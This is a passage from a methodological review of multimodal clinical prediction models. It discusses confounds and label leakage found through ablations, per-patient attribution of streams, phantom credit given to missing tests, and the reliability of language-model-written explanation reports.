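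Later studies of DAIC-WOZ and its extended version have handled the prompts in different ways. Tang and colleagues removed the interviewer's turns. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* takes audio and text only from the participant, but its third input, the timing of the conversation, still depends partly on Ellie. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) acknowledges the shortcut and points to newer datasets, including one of real depression consultations. Weber and colleagues don't mention removing the prompts in their methods section, so their text stream may still contain them.

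### Silences in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus contains recordings of older people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a drawing. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed all the speech from these recordings and joined the remaining audio together. They then trained a speech network on this audio, using five-fold cross-validation and one recording per person. The network identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy.

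The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The researchers repeated the test on Mandarin recordings and on two challenge datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, to find out whether silence is informative in general. The challenge organisers had taken recordings from the Pitt corpus, reduced the noise, evened out the volume and matched the groups by age and gender. The table gives accuracy in percent.

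| Recordings | Full audio | Silences only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Mandarin | 81.0 | 57.3 |

After cleaning, the silences were nearly useless for detecting Alzheimer's. A model that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time, because 168 of the 267 people in the Pitt sample had the disease. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's differ in background noise or other features of the recording environment, though they don't identify which.

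Researchers have since taken more care with these recordings. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) reduces the noise, standardises the loudness and leaves out the recording's duration, which averaged 56 seconds for people with dementia and 47 for controls. Leaving duration out is cautious, because interview length let a model in the SIGMA study score without using the voice. But duration is a harder case than noise, because dementia may make people take longer to describe a picture, and leaving it out could then discard a real sign of the disease.

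### Traces of what clinicians suspected

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, starts antibiotics and asks the nurses to check the patient more often. All of this enters the record before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, so a model can learn to predict sepsis from the doctor's actions.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and staff order a blood test for 40 of these 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that predicts sepsis whenever the test was ordered, regardless of the result, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Removing the laboratory stream would cause a large drop in performance, even if the test results added nothing.

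The procedure records in Guo's intensive care model may work similarly, since staff ventilate patients they already consider in danger. Images can also reflect clinicians' decisions. Liu and colleagues cite a study that traced a bias in a widely used set of brain tumour scans to the radiologists' choice of which slices to include. Ellie's follow-up questions are a related case, because her operator asked them in response to what the participant had disclosed.

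A hospital can legitimately use a model that relies on doctors' suspicions, as reflected in the tests they order, to forecast how many beds it will need. But the same model would be useless for warning doctors about patients they aren't yet worried about, because it would flag a patient only after the doctor had become suspicious. Researchers can check for this reliance by removing test results while keeping the record that the tests were done, or by using only data from before the first sign of suspicion.

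### Inputs that partly define the outcome

Papers often conclude from an ablation that clinical data matter most. This conclusion can be nearly circular if the clinical stream contains the measurements used to define the label.

Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR-VLM*, built a model that classifies people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented. It uses structural MRI, diffusion MRI (which measures the condition of the brain's white matter) and clinical data (a genetic risk factor and four scores from standard cognitive tests). The first version also took the CDR-SB as an input, a rating of dementia severity that the model was meant to predict as a separate task. They treated this as a leak and retrained the model without it. The table gives balanced accuracy on 474 people, where guessing would score 0.333.

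| Inputs | With CDR-SB | Without CDR-SB |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.700 | 0.666 |
| Clinical data and diffusion MRI | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Clinical data and structural MRI | 0.692 | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.707 | 0.682 |

Diffusion MRI seemed to add almost nothing when the CDR-SB was among the inputs, but it added 0.034 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.060) without the CDR-SB. The measured value of a scan therefore depended on how much of the diagnosis was already in the clinical stream. It also depended on the network, since a simple network using only the clinical data scored 0.705, as high as any version with scans.

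Even without the CDR-SB, the clinical data overlap with the diagnosis. Gidwani and colleagues state that the diagnosis is based partly on cognitive assessment, so any model given cognitive scores has partial access to the answer. The clinical stream's first place shows that cognitive scores reproduce this diagnosis, but not that they contain more information about the disease than a brain scan does. When the same model estimated age, which isn't determined by cognitive testing, the ranking reversed, and the average error was 0.63 years smaller with scans alone than with clinical data alone.

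The study also found a more direct leak. In its second stage, a language model read descriptions of similar patients and proposed a diagnosis, with 94.7% accuracy. The descriptions stated each patient's diagnosis, and the program that selected them also had access to the diagnosis of the patient being diagnosed. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when the diagnoses were hidden.

The overlap is larger in the Parkinson's study. *Dynamic context-aware multi-modal deep learning for longitudinal prediction of Parkinson's disease progression* (Dehghanghanatkaman, 2025) predicted the motor score on the UPDRS, a standard rating of Parkinson's symptoms, for 42 patients over about six months. Six of the nine clinical features come from the patient's earlier motor scores. Using only these nine features, the model explained 98.9% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.73 points. Adding voice, demographics and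 text reduced the error to 0.67 points, on a scale where a clinically important change is about 3 to 5 points.

Using past scores is reasonable in a forecast, because a doctor would have them. But "clinical features provide the strongest signal" then means mainly that the last score predicts the next one. The study doesn't report the baseline to beat, a forecast that simply repeats the last score. The paper credits voice with a 2.7% improvement, but that figure comes from adding voice and demographics together. Adding voice to clinical data and demographics reduces the error by about 1%.

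The text stream has a more serious flaw, because it includes information from the visits that the model is meant to predict. The text is a generated summary of each patient's average motor score and its trend, calculated over the complete visit history and supplied at every time point. Text brought the largest reported gain of any added stream, but that gain may come from future scores, which a clinic would not have.

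### A baseline trained only on the suspected confound

The easiest check is to train a model on only the suspected confound, such as the silences, the interviewer's words or the recording's length. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) did this for five collections of clinical speech. The table gives F1, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, for models using features from a pretrained speech network.

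| Collection | Prediction | Speakers | Full audio | Silences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Speech disorder | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

UCLASS gives the clearest result. All its speakers stutter, so the researchers predicted where each recording was made rather than a diagnosis, and the silence in the recordings was enough to do this well. If a hospital recorded its patients at one site and its controls at another, a model could predict the diagnosis by recognizing the site.

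The depression result is much weaker evidence of a confound, though it looks just as alarming. Answering "not depressed" for everyone would score about 0.66, so the model learned little from either the silences or the full audio. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them leaves three people, too few for a firm conclusion. For MDVR-KCL, the model did far worse on the silences than on the full audio, which is some evidence against a constant background cue. A confound-only score therefore needs to be compared with both the full model's score and the score of the best constant guess.

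A high score shows that the confound could have produced the result, but the full model may have used something else. A low score rules out only the confound the researcher thought to test, and only for that type of model. On the original Pitt silences, for example, standard acoustic features gave at most 87.6%, compared with 98.9% for the fine-tuned network. Silence may also contain signs of disease, such as laboured breathing.

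### Removing or changing part of a stream

A researcher can test whether the model needs the confound by removing it and leaving the rest of the stream intact. Burdisso and colleagues did this kind of ablation when they compared the two halves of the interview. Training on the participant's turns alone is another example.

Cutting out segments doesn't remove a confound that runs through the whole recording. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the Pitt participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still diagnosed the participant correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The cue was evidently in the background while people spoke, so deleting the silences would not have removed it. Similarly, deleting Ellie's question about therapy leaves the participant's answer in the transcript.

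The researcher can instead change a confound of this kind. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) added noise and echo to the ADReSSo recordings and counted how many predictions changed. They also shifted the network's internal representation in the direction that noise moves it. With the strongest noise, this shift changed 42% of the predictions, and shifting the other way reversed the effect on the scores.

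This shows that the model is sensitive to noise, but not that noise explains its accuracy. The original recordings had similar noise levels in both groups, so the measured noise level could hardly have helped the model tell them apart. Echo is more likely to have helped, because its measured level differed between the groups in the training data. Yet adding echo consistently changed fewer predictions than adding noise. As with masking, some predictions may have changed only because the altered recordings were unlike the training data.

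### Matching the groups

Matching means selecting patients and controls so that they are alike in age, gender or another property that the model might use. It removes only differences in the properties that the researcher matched. The ADReSSo groups match in age and gender but differ in echo. The ANDROIDS groups match in age, gender and education, but the interviewer's side of the recording still separated them almost perfectly. Matching also leaves less data. ADReSS has 156 recordings, compared with 552 in the full corpus.

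When matching would leave too few people, reporting results separately for each group can reveal a similar problem. Weber and colleagues combined audio, text and features derived from both, and reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the DAIC-WOZ test set. It was 0.91 for men but only 0.57 for women. Their published rates imply that the model identified all seven depressed men but only one of the seven depressed women. Depression was about equally common in men and women in this test set, so the model may have learned to treat a male voice as a sign of depression, though fourteen cases are too few to be sure. An ablation on the whole group would have shown only that audio improved average performance.

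### Testing on recordings from elsewhere

A confound specific to one clinic's equipment or procedure should not help a model predict at another clinic. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, trained models on five versions of the Pitt recordings and tested them on the Lu corpus, which uses the same picture but different people and recording conditions.

The model trained on the original recordings did best on the Lu corpus, with a macro-F1 of 0.745, although the finding about silences suggested it would do worst. Models trained on denoised versions generally did worse. One reason may be that the Lu recordings are also unprocessed, so denoising the training data made the two sets less alike. When Sun and colleagues denoised both sets with the same method, results were better than when they denoised only the training set. The Lu corpus has just 56 recordings,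 so small differences between the models mean little. Still, a model can apparently learn something useful from confounded data, and cleaning the data doesn't guarantee that the model will work on other datasets.

A fall in performance at a new site is also hard to interpret, because the patients, the equipment and the way doctors assign the diagnosis may all differ. Good performance is reassuring only if the confound is absent from the new data. The extended version of DAIC-WOZ uses the same style of interview and kind of follow-up questions, so a model that relies on the interviewer's prompts could also perform well there.

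Testing on data from another study is least likely to catch inputs that help define the label, because the overlap exists wherever doctors use the same tests. Gidwani and colleagues tested their model on 1,048 people from another study, where it separated normal from impaired cognition with a balanced accuracy of 0.787. This is good evidence that the model works with other scanners, but the clinical stream still contained cognitive scores and the diagnosis still depended on cognition. To measure how much information each stream contains about the disease itself, they propose using a label that doesn't depend on cognitive tests, such as a PET scan for amyloid.

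## Explaining one patient's prediction, with all streams or with some missing

Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient an 80% probability of depression, and the doctor asks which recording led to that prediction. An ablation table doesn't show this, because it measures how removing each stream changes accuracy across all patients. Even if removing the voice lowers accuracy the most, this patient may have an unremarkable voice and an alarming transcript. A stream's average effect on predicted risk could also be zero even though it strongly affects every patient's prediction, if it raises the risk by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 20 points for the other half.

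Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, compare two clips of motorcycling from video classification. In one, the motorcycle is hard to see, so the sound can contribute more. In the other, a wheel is clearly visible, so the picture can contribute more. They also assembled a set of clips across which sound and picture contribute about equally on average, although individual clips can depend mainly on one of them.

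Each clip's Shapley values were based on whether the model gave the right answer from the picture, the sound or both. A clinic can't do this for a new patient because it doesn't yet know the right answer, so it has to explain the model's output instead.

### Shares in a late-fusion model

The output is easiest to divide in a late-fusion model. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, built one to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One network reads hourly vital signs and similar measurements, and another reads the clinical notes. The system converts each network's probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and standardises the result so that the average is 0. A logistic regression then adds up the two results, z₁ and z₂:

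log-odds of death = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

share of stream i = |wᵢzᵢ| / (|w₁z₁| + |w₂z₂|)

The contributions wᵢzᵢ are exact, because they are the numbers that the final step adds together, but the shares leave out their signs. If the vital signs contribute +1.5 and the notes −0.4, the shares are 79% and 21%, even though the notes lowered the risk. Like the shares in Gapp and colleagues' occlusion measure, these also leave out how large the effects are, so a report for a doctor should include the signed contributions.

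Across 2,448 test stays, the median share was about 0.63 for vital signs and 0.37 for notes. In roughly half of the stays, the notes had a share between 0.25 and 0.45, and in a few, one stream had more than 0.80.

The vital signs have the larger typical share, but the notes seem more useful. When one stream is missing, the system falls back on a recalibrated version of the other stream's model, and AUPRC drops from 0.565 to 0.456 without the notes and to 0.473 without the vital signs. Part of each drop comes from the recalibration. With the original single-stream models, AUPRC would drop by 0.080 without the notes and by 0.039 without the vital signs. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but the notes could be more useful despite their smaller share because a stream can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

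Bakumenko and colleagues also compared the two networks' separate predictions:

| Separate predictions | Share of stays | Average combined risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50% | 78.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| One above, one below | 16.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% |
| Both above 50% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 66.9% |

They recommend looking at the shares when the networks disagree, because these patients die far more often than patients for whom both networks predict a low risk. However, many of the disagreements arise because the notes network overestimates the risk. In 360 of the 394 disagreements, only the notes network predicted a risk above 50%. It predicted a risk that high for 485 stays in total, and about 37% of those patients died.

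The shares explain only the final step. Bakumenko and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out what the notes network responded to, and one of the phrases that raised the predicted risk was "poor prognosis". A large share for the notes can therefore mean that the model is repeating a doctor's forecast.

Exact shares of this kind aren't available when a model mixes its streams earlier. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* offers a substitute, also for intensive care. Its model has ten routes: one for each of three streams, six for ordered pairs (such as notes interpreted in light of the X-ray) and one for all three. For each patient, the model calculates a weight for each route. But it multiplies these weights by vectors that can differ in size and direction, so a route with a large weight may still have little effect. As with attention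 weights, the researcher should check the route weights by disabling a route and seeing how much that patient's prediction changes.

### Errors near the decision threshold and far from it

*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a missing stream affects individual patients. Its example is a model that estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates a form of heart failure that needs referral. The model uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), which is available almost everywhere, and an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that is often unavailable.

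They mask streams in the trained model because a hospital without an echocardiogram would go on using the model it has.

The analysis has three parts:

- **Type of error.** A prediction is correct if it falls on the right side of 40% and is close to the true value, imprecise if it falls on the right side but is further off, and critical if it falls on the wrong side.
- **Responsible stream.** The researcher removes each stream in turn and assigns the patient to the stream whose removal increases the error most.
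- **Visibility.** Some patients are on the right side of 40% with all streams and on the wrong side with one missing. The failure is loud if the new prediction is near 40% and silent if it is far away.

Suppose a patient's true value is 35%, the full model predicts 37%, and "near" means within five points. If the model predicts 42% without the echocardiogram, the failure is loud because a careful doctor might double-check a borderline result, whereas a prediction of 55% is a silent failure because the heart looks healthy.

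This distinction is practical because it uses only the prediction's distance from the threshold, which the hospital can see. But a monitor that flags every borderline prediction will also flag many correct ones, so its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many failures it catches.

Bui and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which stream carried the information. The echocardiogram was informative in about 82% of cases, and in the other 18% the model had to use the ECG. With all 12 random seeds, removing the echocardiogram did more harm than removing the ECG, raising the average error by 5.5 points compared with 1.8. The method assigned 67% of patients to the echocardiogram and 33% to the ECG. It therefore ranked the two streams correctly but assigned the ECG considerably more patients than the 18% who depended on it by design.

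About a third of the failures were silent whichever stream was missing (0.31 for the echocardiogram and 0.32 for the ECG), so a failure was no more likely to go unnoticed when the more valuable stream was missing.

With only two streams, removing one is the same as using the other alone, so the researchers added simulated laboratory results as a third. Among 225 test cases, the method assigned 125 to the echocardiogram, 56 to the ECG and 44 to the laboratory results. Removing either the ECG or the laboratory results alone raised the average error by less than one point, yet the method assigned 44% of the cases to one of these two streams. It assigns every patient to a stream, even if removing that stream makes almost no difference, so the size of the difference should be reported with the assignment.

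The only results from real patients are averages over 245 test cases:

| Inputs | Mean absolute error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 | 0.750 |

Without the echocardiogram, the error nearly doubles. Some of this increase may come from the zeros themselves, since the model was trained only on complete data. Masking the ECG raises the error by almost half but lowers AUROC by only 0.016, which suggests that the masking mostly shifted the predictions without changing the order of the patients much.

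Bui and colleagues have not yet applied any of the three per-patient analyses to real patients. They also haven't reported confidence intervals, results for models trained on one stream, or results by sex, age and race. The method works as designed on artificial data, but nobody knows how often a real heart model fails silently.

### Credit for tests the patient never had

A missing stream can also distort the explanation, because attribution methods can assign importance to whatever input replaces it. Firuz Kamalov measured this in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* and called it phantom attribution.

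The study used complete data for six streams from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov always kept the cognitive tests and demographic details, which any clinic would have, and hid the four costly streams in all 15 possible combinations. The costly streams were MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid measurements and the APOE genotype, which affects the risk of the disease. After each prediction, Kamalov restored the hidden data to see what difference they made.

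If φₖ is the Shapley value of stream k for one patient's prediction, then:

phantom attribution = sum of |φₖ| over the absent streams / sum of |φₖ| over all streams

Suppose an explanation assigns +0.20 to cognition, +0.08 to MRI, +0.04 to demographics, +0.08 to amyloid PET and zero to the other two streams. If the patient never had a PET scan, phantom attribution is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%.

Kamalov compared five ways of handling a missing stream. The table shows averages over all 15 combinations. The last two columns give phantom attribution when the reference for the Shapley values is an entirely average patient and when it is a sample of real participants.

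| Handling of the missing stream | AUROC | Average patient | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the training average | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Estimate it 20 times from the other streams | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Fill in the average and flag it as missing | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Use a learned placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Leave the stream out of the network's input | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

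With real participants as the reference, absent streams received 12% to 23% of the credit. Their share was 5% to 10% when one stream was missing and 28% to 45% when all four were. An even split among the six streams would have given those four 67%, so the models relied more on the data they had. Amyloid PET received the most credit when absent, and it was also the stream most often missing for the study's other participants.

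The zero in the first row comes from the arithmetic. If the missing PET result is filled in with the training average and the reference is also the training average, replacing one with the other changes nothing, so PET gets zero whatever the model has learned.

When the reference is a set of real participants, filling in the average value for a missing PET scan can credit PET with changing the prediction, even though the patient had no scan. Suppose the model predicts a 60% risk for people with a high amyloid level on PET and 10% for people with a low one, and half the participants are in each group. The average prediction is 35%. The average amyloid level lies between the groups, where few people are, and the model might predict 20% there. Filling in this level for a patient without a scan would then credit PET with lowering the risk by 15 points. In a linear model, this credit would be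 zero because the prediction at the average level would equal the average prediction.

Kamalov recommends using real participants as the default reference and says a phantom attribution figure can't be interpreted without knowing the reference. The low figure for flagged averages is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the model's predictions are better, because all five methods had similar AUROCs.

Phantom attribution isn't always a mistake by the model. Kamalov points out that it combines credit for invented values with the effect of knowing that a test is missing, which can be informative in ordinary records because doctors don't order tests at random. That effect is unlikely to explain these results, because the models were trained on people with complete data and any gaps in training were random. A better explanation is that a model can infer something about a missing PET result from the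 patient's cognitive scores, whereas the reference takes PET results from other people regardless of their scores, so even a perfect model would differ somewhat from the reference.

A doctor who reads that PET raised the risk will assume that the patient had a scan, even if there was none. One solution is to compare the patient with people who lack the same tests and divide the credit only among the observed streams. Another is to label any credit given to missing streams. The CERD model of Wan and colleagues reconstructs missing streams, marks them as generated and gives them less weight. In their ADHD data, the contribution of behaviour and environment fell from 34.6% when observed to 25.5% when generated. That is still a large share for data nobody collected, but the doctor can at least see that it was generated.

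Filling in missing values can also distort the scores of individual features. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers hospitals that each record different features. Filling in the missing values before computing Shapley values produced mean squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods that left them unfilled.

### Reports written by language models

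Some systems pass the contribution scores to a language model, which writes a short report for the doctor. Kamalov tested this with three open-weight Qwen2.5 models (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 5.5. The four models wrote 51,200 reports in total, all about the same 40 people with different streams hidden.

There were four sets of instructions. The first, a basic prompt, supplied the scores, including any phantom credit, and listed the observed streams without mentioning that others were missing. The second named the missing tests and told the model to mention them. The third required the model to fill in a template with a field for missing tests and a statement about whether each would change the prediction. The fourth added a program that checked the claims in the template and sent errors back for up to three rounds of revision.

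The table shows what percentage of missing tests the reports identified as missing, and what percentage of their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct. The prediction counted as changed if restoring the hidden data moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points.

| Instructions | Missing tests named, Qwen | Missing tests named, Sonnet | Effect of test correct, Qwen | Effect of test correct, Sonnet |
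|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.9 | 90.0 | 38.7 | 16.8 |
| Missing tests named in prompt | 88.1 | 88.2 | 26.8 | 6.3 |
| Template | 84.8 | 94.5 | 40.5 | 81.5 |
| Template and checking | 83.6 | 95.2 | 69.4 | 99.9 |

Telling the Qwen models what was missing made them much more likely to mention it. The share of relevant claims that cited absent tests as evidence also fell, from 2.1% to 0.1%. As a side effect, 3.0% of the Qwen reports described an observed stream as unavailable when nothing was missing. None did so with the template, which let the model write "none".

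Phantom attribution made reports somewhat more likely to cite an absent test as evidence. Kamalov found that the odds of this doubled as the phantom share of credit went from 0% to 100%, so a rise of 10 percentage points would increase the odds by about 7%.

The statements about missing tests were much less reliable. Restoring a test changed the prediction in only 26% of the cases covered by claims in the Qwen reports and 17% of those covered by claims in the Sonnet reports. Always claiming that a test would not change the prediction would therefore have been right about 74% and 83% of the time, respectively. Before checking, neither the Qwen models nor Sonnet beat that baseline, and the Qwen models were still below it afterwards.

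Across all four sets of instructions, the Qwen reports predicted a change too often (71% of their claims), while Sonnet's predicted no change in 76% of theirs. But Sonnet's tendency must have depended on the instructions, because its 94% error rate in free prose is hard to explain unless it mostly wrote there that the missing test would matter.

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models that process images and text whether restoring a missing input would change their answer, then restored it. The models were strongly biased towards predicting no change, and their answers changed more often than they had predicted in 78 of 80 settings. On the film-genre task, restoring the poster or plot summary changed a median of 70% of answers, while the median predicted rate was below 10% on every task. The prompt had some influence on the predictions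 because it said that repeating the current answer was normal. For two models, removing this statement raised the predicted rate on the film-genre task from 10% to 32%, which was still well below the actual rate in most settings.

The language models in the dementia study could not have known the answer, because the contribution scores describe the prediction that the model made, not the one it would make with a PET result. Checking helped because the program had the hidden PET result. Nobody has that result for a real patient, so a clinic can't expect the 99.9% accuracy that Sonnet reached.

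The clinic can instead run the prediction model with several plausible results. If the current risk is 40%, and the model predicts 65% with a positive scan and 25% with a negative one, the report can state all three numbers. Kamalov similarly recommends that reports say how a result would change the prediction only if the model has been rerun with that result. These statements describe only how the model would respond, and a 10-point change in predicted risk may not affect treatment.

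Checking did little to reduce another common error, getting the direction of an effect wrong. The Qwen reports were right about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk in 86% to 88% of claims under all four sets of instructions. The checking program missed most of the errors because it rarely recognised these claims in prose. In one sample, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language-model judge found 8,615 about direction alone. In annotations confirmed by a doctor, 27 of 50 Qwen reports contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient. The program had flagged none of these 27 reports. A "verified" report can therefore still contain errors in claims the program did not recognise.

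Larger models did better. With the template, accuracy on direction rose from 74% for the smallest Qwen model to 92% for the largest, and the judge found no errors in Sonnet's sample. The judges were also Claude models, which could have favoured Sonnet, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a similar result outside medicine, with a judge from another company. In that study, five language models explained unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education from SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, got the direction right in 98.6% of cases, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini.

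Most of the errors in that study made the explanation sound more sensible. In 86% of them, the report presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that greater experience goes with stability and commitment.

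In a clinic, this kind of error could hide the most useful part of an explanation, the signs that the model has learned something wrong. If a depression model has learned to predict lower risk when a recording is noisy, its contribution scores may look odd enough for someone to investigate. A language model that rewrites the scores as a plausible clinical story would hide the oddity, so the doctor should see the original scores next to the report.

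## How far an ablation result describes the model's reasoning

The strongest of the four claims listed at the start is that a model reasons from a stream as a clinician would. Two recent papers make versions of this claim based on ablations, one about Guo's intensive care model and the other about an autism screening system.

### Clinical reasoning in the intensive care model

Guo writes that the model's use of its streams "closely mirrors how clinicians reason about critically ill patients". In Guo's account, interventions such as ventilation indicate how ill a patient is, physical responses such as urine output help confirm or rule out the danger, and background information gives context but is rarely decisive.

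Some of the results fit. Masking data on procedures reduced the model's ability to identify patients who would die the most, and masking data on outputs caused the most false alarms. Guo also points out that the model learned this order of importance from the records rather than being programmed with it.

Other results are hard to reconcile with how a clinician would judge the same patient. Masking the bedside measurements had almost no effect, even though they include vital signs, which intensive care staff watch around the clock. Masking demographics and admission details, which include race and type of insurance, reduced the model's performance more.

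Guo's results for pairs of streams show little sign that another stream made up for the loss of vital signs, which could have hidden their importance. Masking vital signs together with any other stream lowered AUPRC by at most 0.01 more than masking the other stream alone.

Guo compared the model with other models, not with clinicians. Supporting the claim would require a study in which clinicians estimate the risk for the same patients with and without each type of record, and their estimates change in a similar way to the model's. The ablation supports only the narrower claim that this model misses many more deaths when zeros replace the procedure records. Those records partly reflect what staff already believed about the patient, so the model may be using clinicians' conclusions without reproducing any of their reasoning.

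### The evidence branch in ASDchat

*A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ASDchat, which screens children for autism from a five- to ten-minute recording of play and conversation with an adult. One branch computes a probability from the video, the sound and the pattern of turn-taking. The other, the evidence branch, lists behaviours and when they occur, for example that the child did not respond to the examiner at about 120 seconds. The behaviour categories come from ADOS-2, a standard observation schedule for assessing autism.

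Removing the evidence branch lowered the model's AUC from 0.953 to 0.888 in a sample of 350 autistic and 370 typically developing children. The standard deviations across five folds were 0.021 with the branch and 0.036 without it, so the drop is probably real. Chen and colleagues conclude that the branch "grounds the model's decisions in observable behavioral markers".

To compute the probability, the system runs the evidence branch's language model on 64 video frames and an instruction, and averages the internal values in the last layer without generating any text. It joins this average to the other branch's representation of the recording and to a first estimate of the probability, then passes everything through an extra layer and a new classifier. The written list of behaviours is a separate output and does not influence the probability.

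Removing the evidence branch takes away a large network's representation of the video, an extra layer and a second classifier, any of which could account for the lost performance. The choice of network affects performance. When Chen and colleagues replaced the network with an older one from the same family, the AUC was 0.860, lower than without the branch.

Their reading has some support. They trained the language model to describe behaviour and the other branch to predict expert-reviewed answers to questions about the child's responses, eye contact and vocalisation. The system's internal representations therefore probably contain information about behaviour, but the training is much weaker evidence that the decision depends on that information.

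The training also includes a "faithfulness term", which pushes the probability towards 50% when every frame is plain grey. This gives some assurance that the prediction depends on what the frames show, but not that it depends on the child's behaviour. The software blanks out the background of each frame but can't separate the child from the examiner, so the system could be using the examiner's behaviour, much as some models of the DAIC-WOZ interviews used the interviewer's questions.

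### Two rules with the same ablation scores

Ablation shows that a model's output depends on an input, but not which computation links the two, because different computations can produce the same dependence.

Suppose the clinic has 100 patients, half of them depressed. Let v be 1 if the patient's voice is flat and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the transcript contains hopeless statements and 0 otherwise. In these data, every depressed patient has both signs and nobody else has either. The clinic has two models:

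- Model A: risk = v × t, so the patient needs both signs.
- Model B: risk = v + t − v × t, so either sign is enough.

Both models predict 1 for all the depressed patients and 0 for everyone else. They also get the same scores in every ablation:

| Test | AUROC, model A | AUROC, model B | Squared error, model A | Squared error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
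| One stream set to its average | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One stream shuffled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both streams set to their averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Retrained without one stream | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either stream gives the same result, and Shapley values calculated from these scores are also identical. But if a new patient has a flat voice and says nothing hopeless, model A predicts a risk of 0 and model B a risk of 1. A doctor who diagnoses depression only when both signs are present reasons like model A, but the clinic cannot tell from the table which model it has.

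A more careful analysis could tell the two models apart, because after shuffling, model A's errors are all missed diagnoses and model B's are all false alarms. Testing the models on patients with only one sign would be even simpler, though the researcher would first have to think of the rival rule.

Other models are harder to distinguish from model A. If flat voices always came with a hum in the recording, a model that measured the hum would match model A in every row, including the type of mistake. A program that looked up the answer in a list of the four possible combinations would agree with model A for every patient, real or invented. Someone would have to examine the program itself to find out that it never multiplies anything.

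### Backup routes and altered models

Redundancy can also hide how much a model uses a stream, as it did for text and voice in the clinic's three-stream example. In Guo's study, masking medications lowered recall by 0.06 with procedures present and by 0.28 with procedures absent. One explanation is that either stream alone is enough to push many patients' predicted risk above the threshold, as in model B.

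A model may also compute its answer differently once a stream is missing. This is obvious with retraining, but even a model that isn't retrained can have learned more than one way to reach a prediction. Chen and colleagues trained ASDchat with random stream dropout, leaving out each stream with a probability of 0.3. With video alone, the AUC was 0.948, almost as high as with all streams. This is good evidence that video is sufficient, but weak evidence about how the system uses sound and turn-taking when they are available, because it was also trained to predict without them.

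### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The classic demonstration of this problem is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. They simulated the chip, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

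Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Each of the other 385 transistors was necessary for only one or two of the games. A researcher who treated the chip like a brain might wrongly conclude that a transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game.

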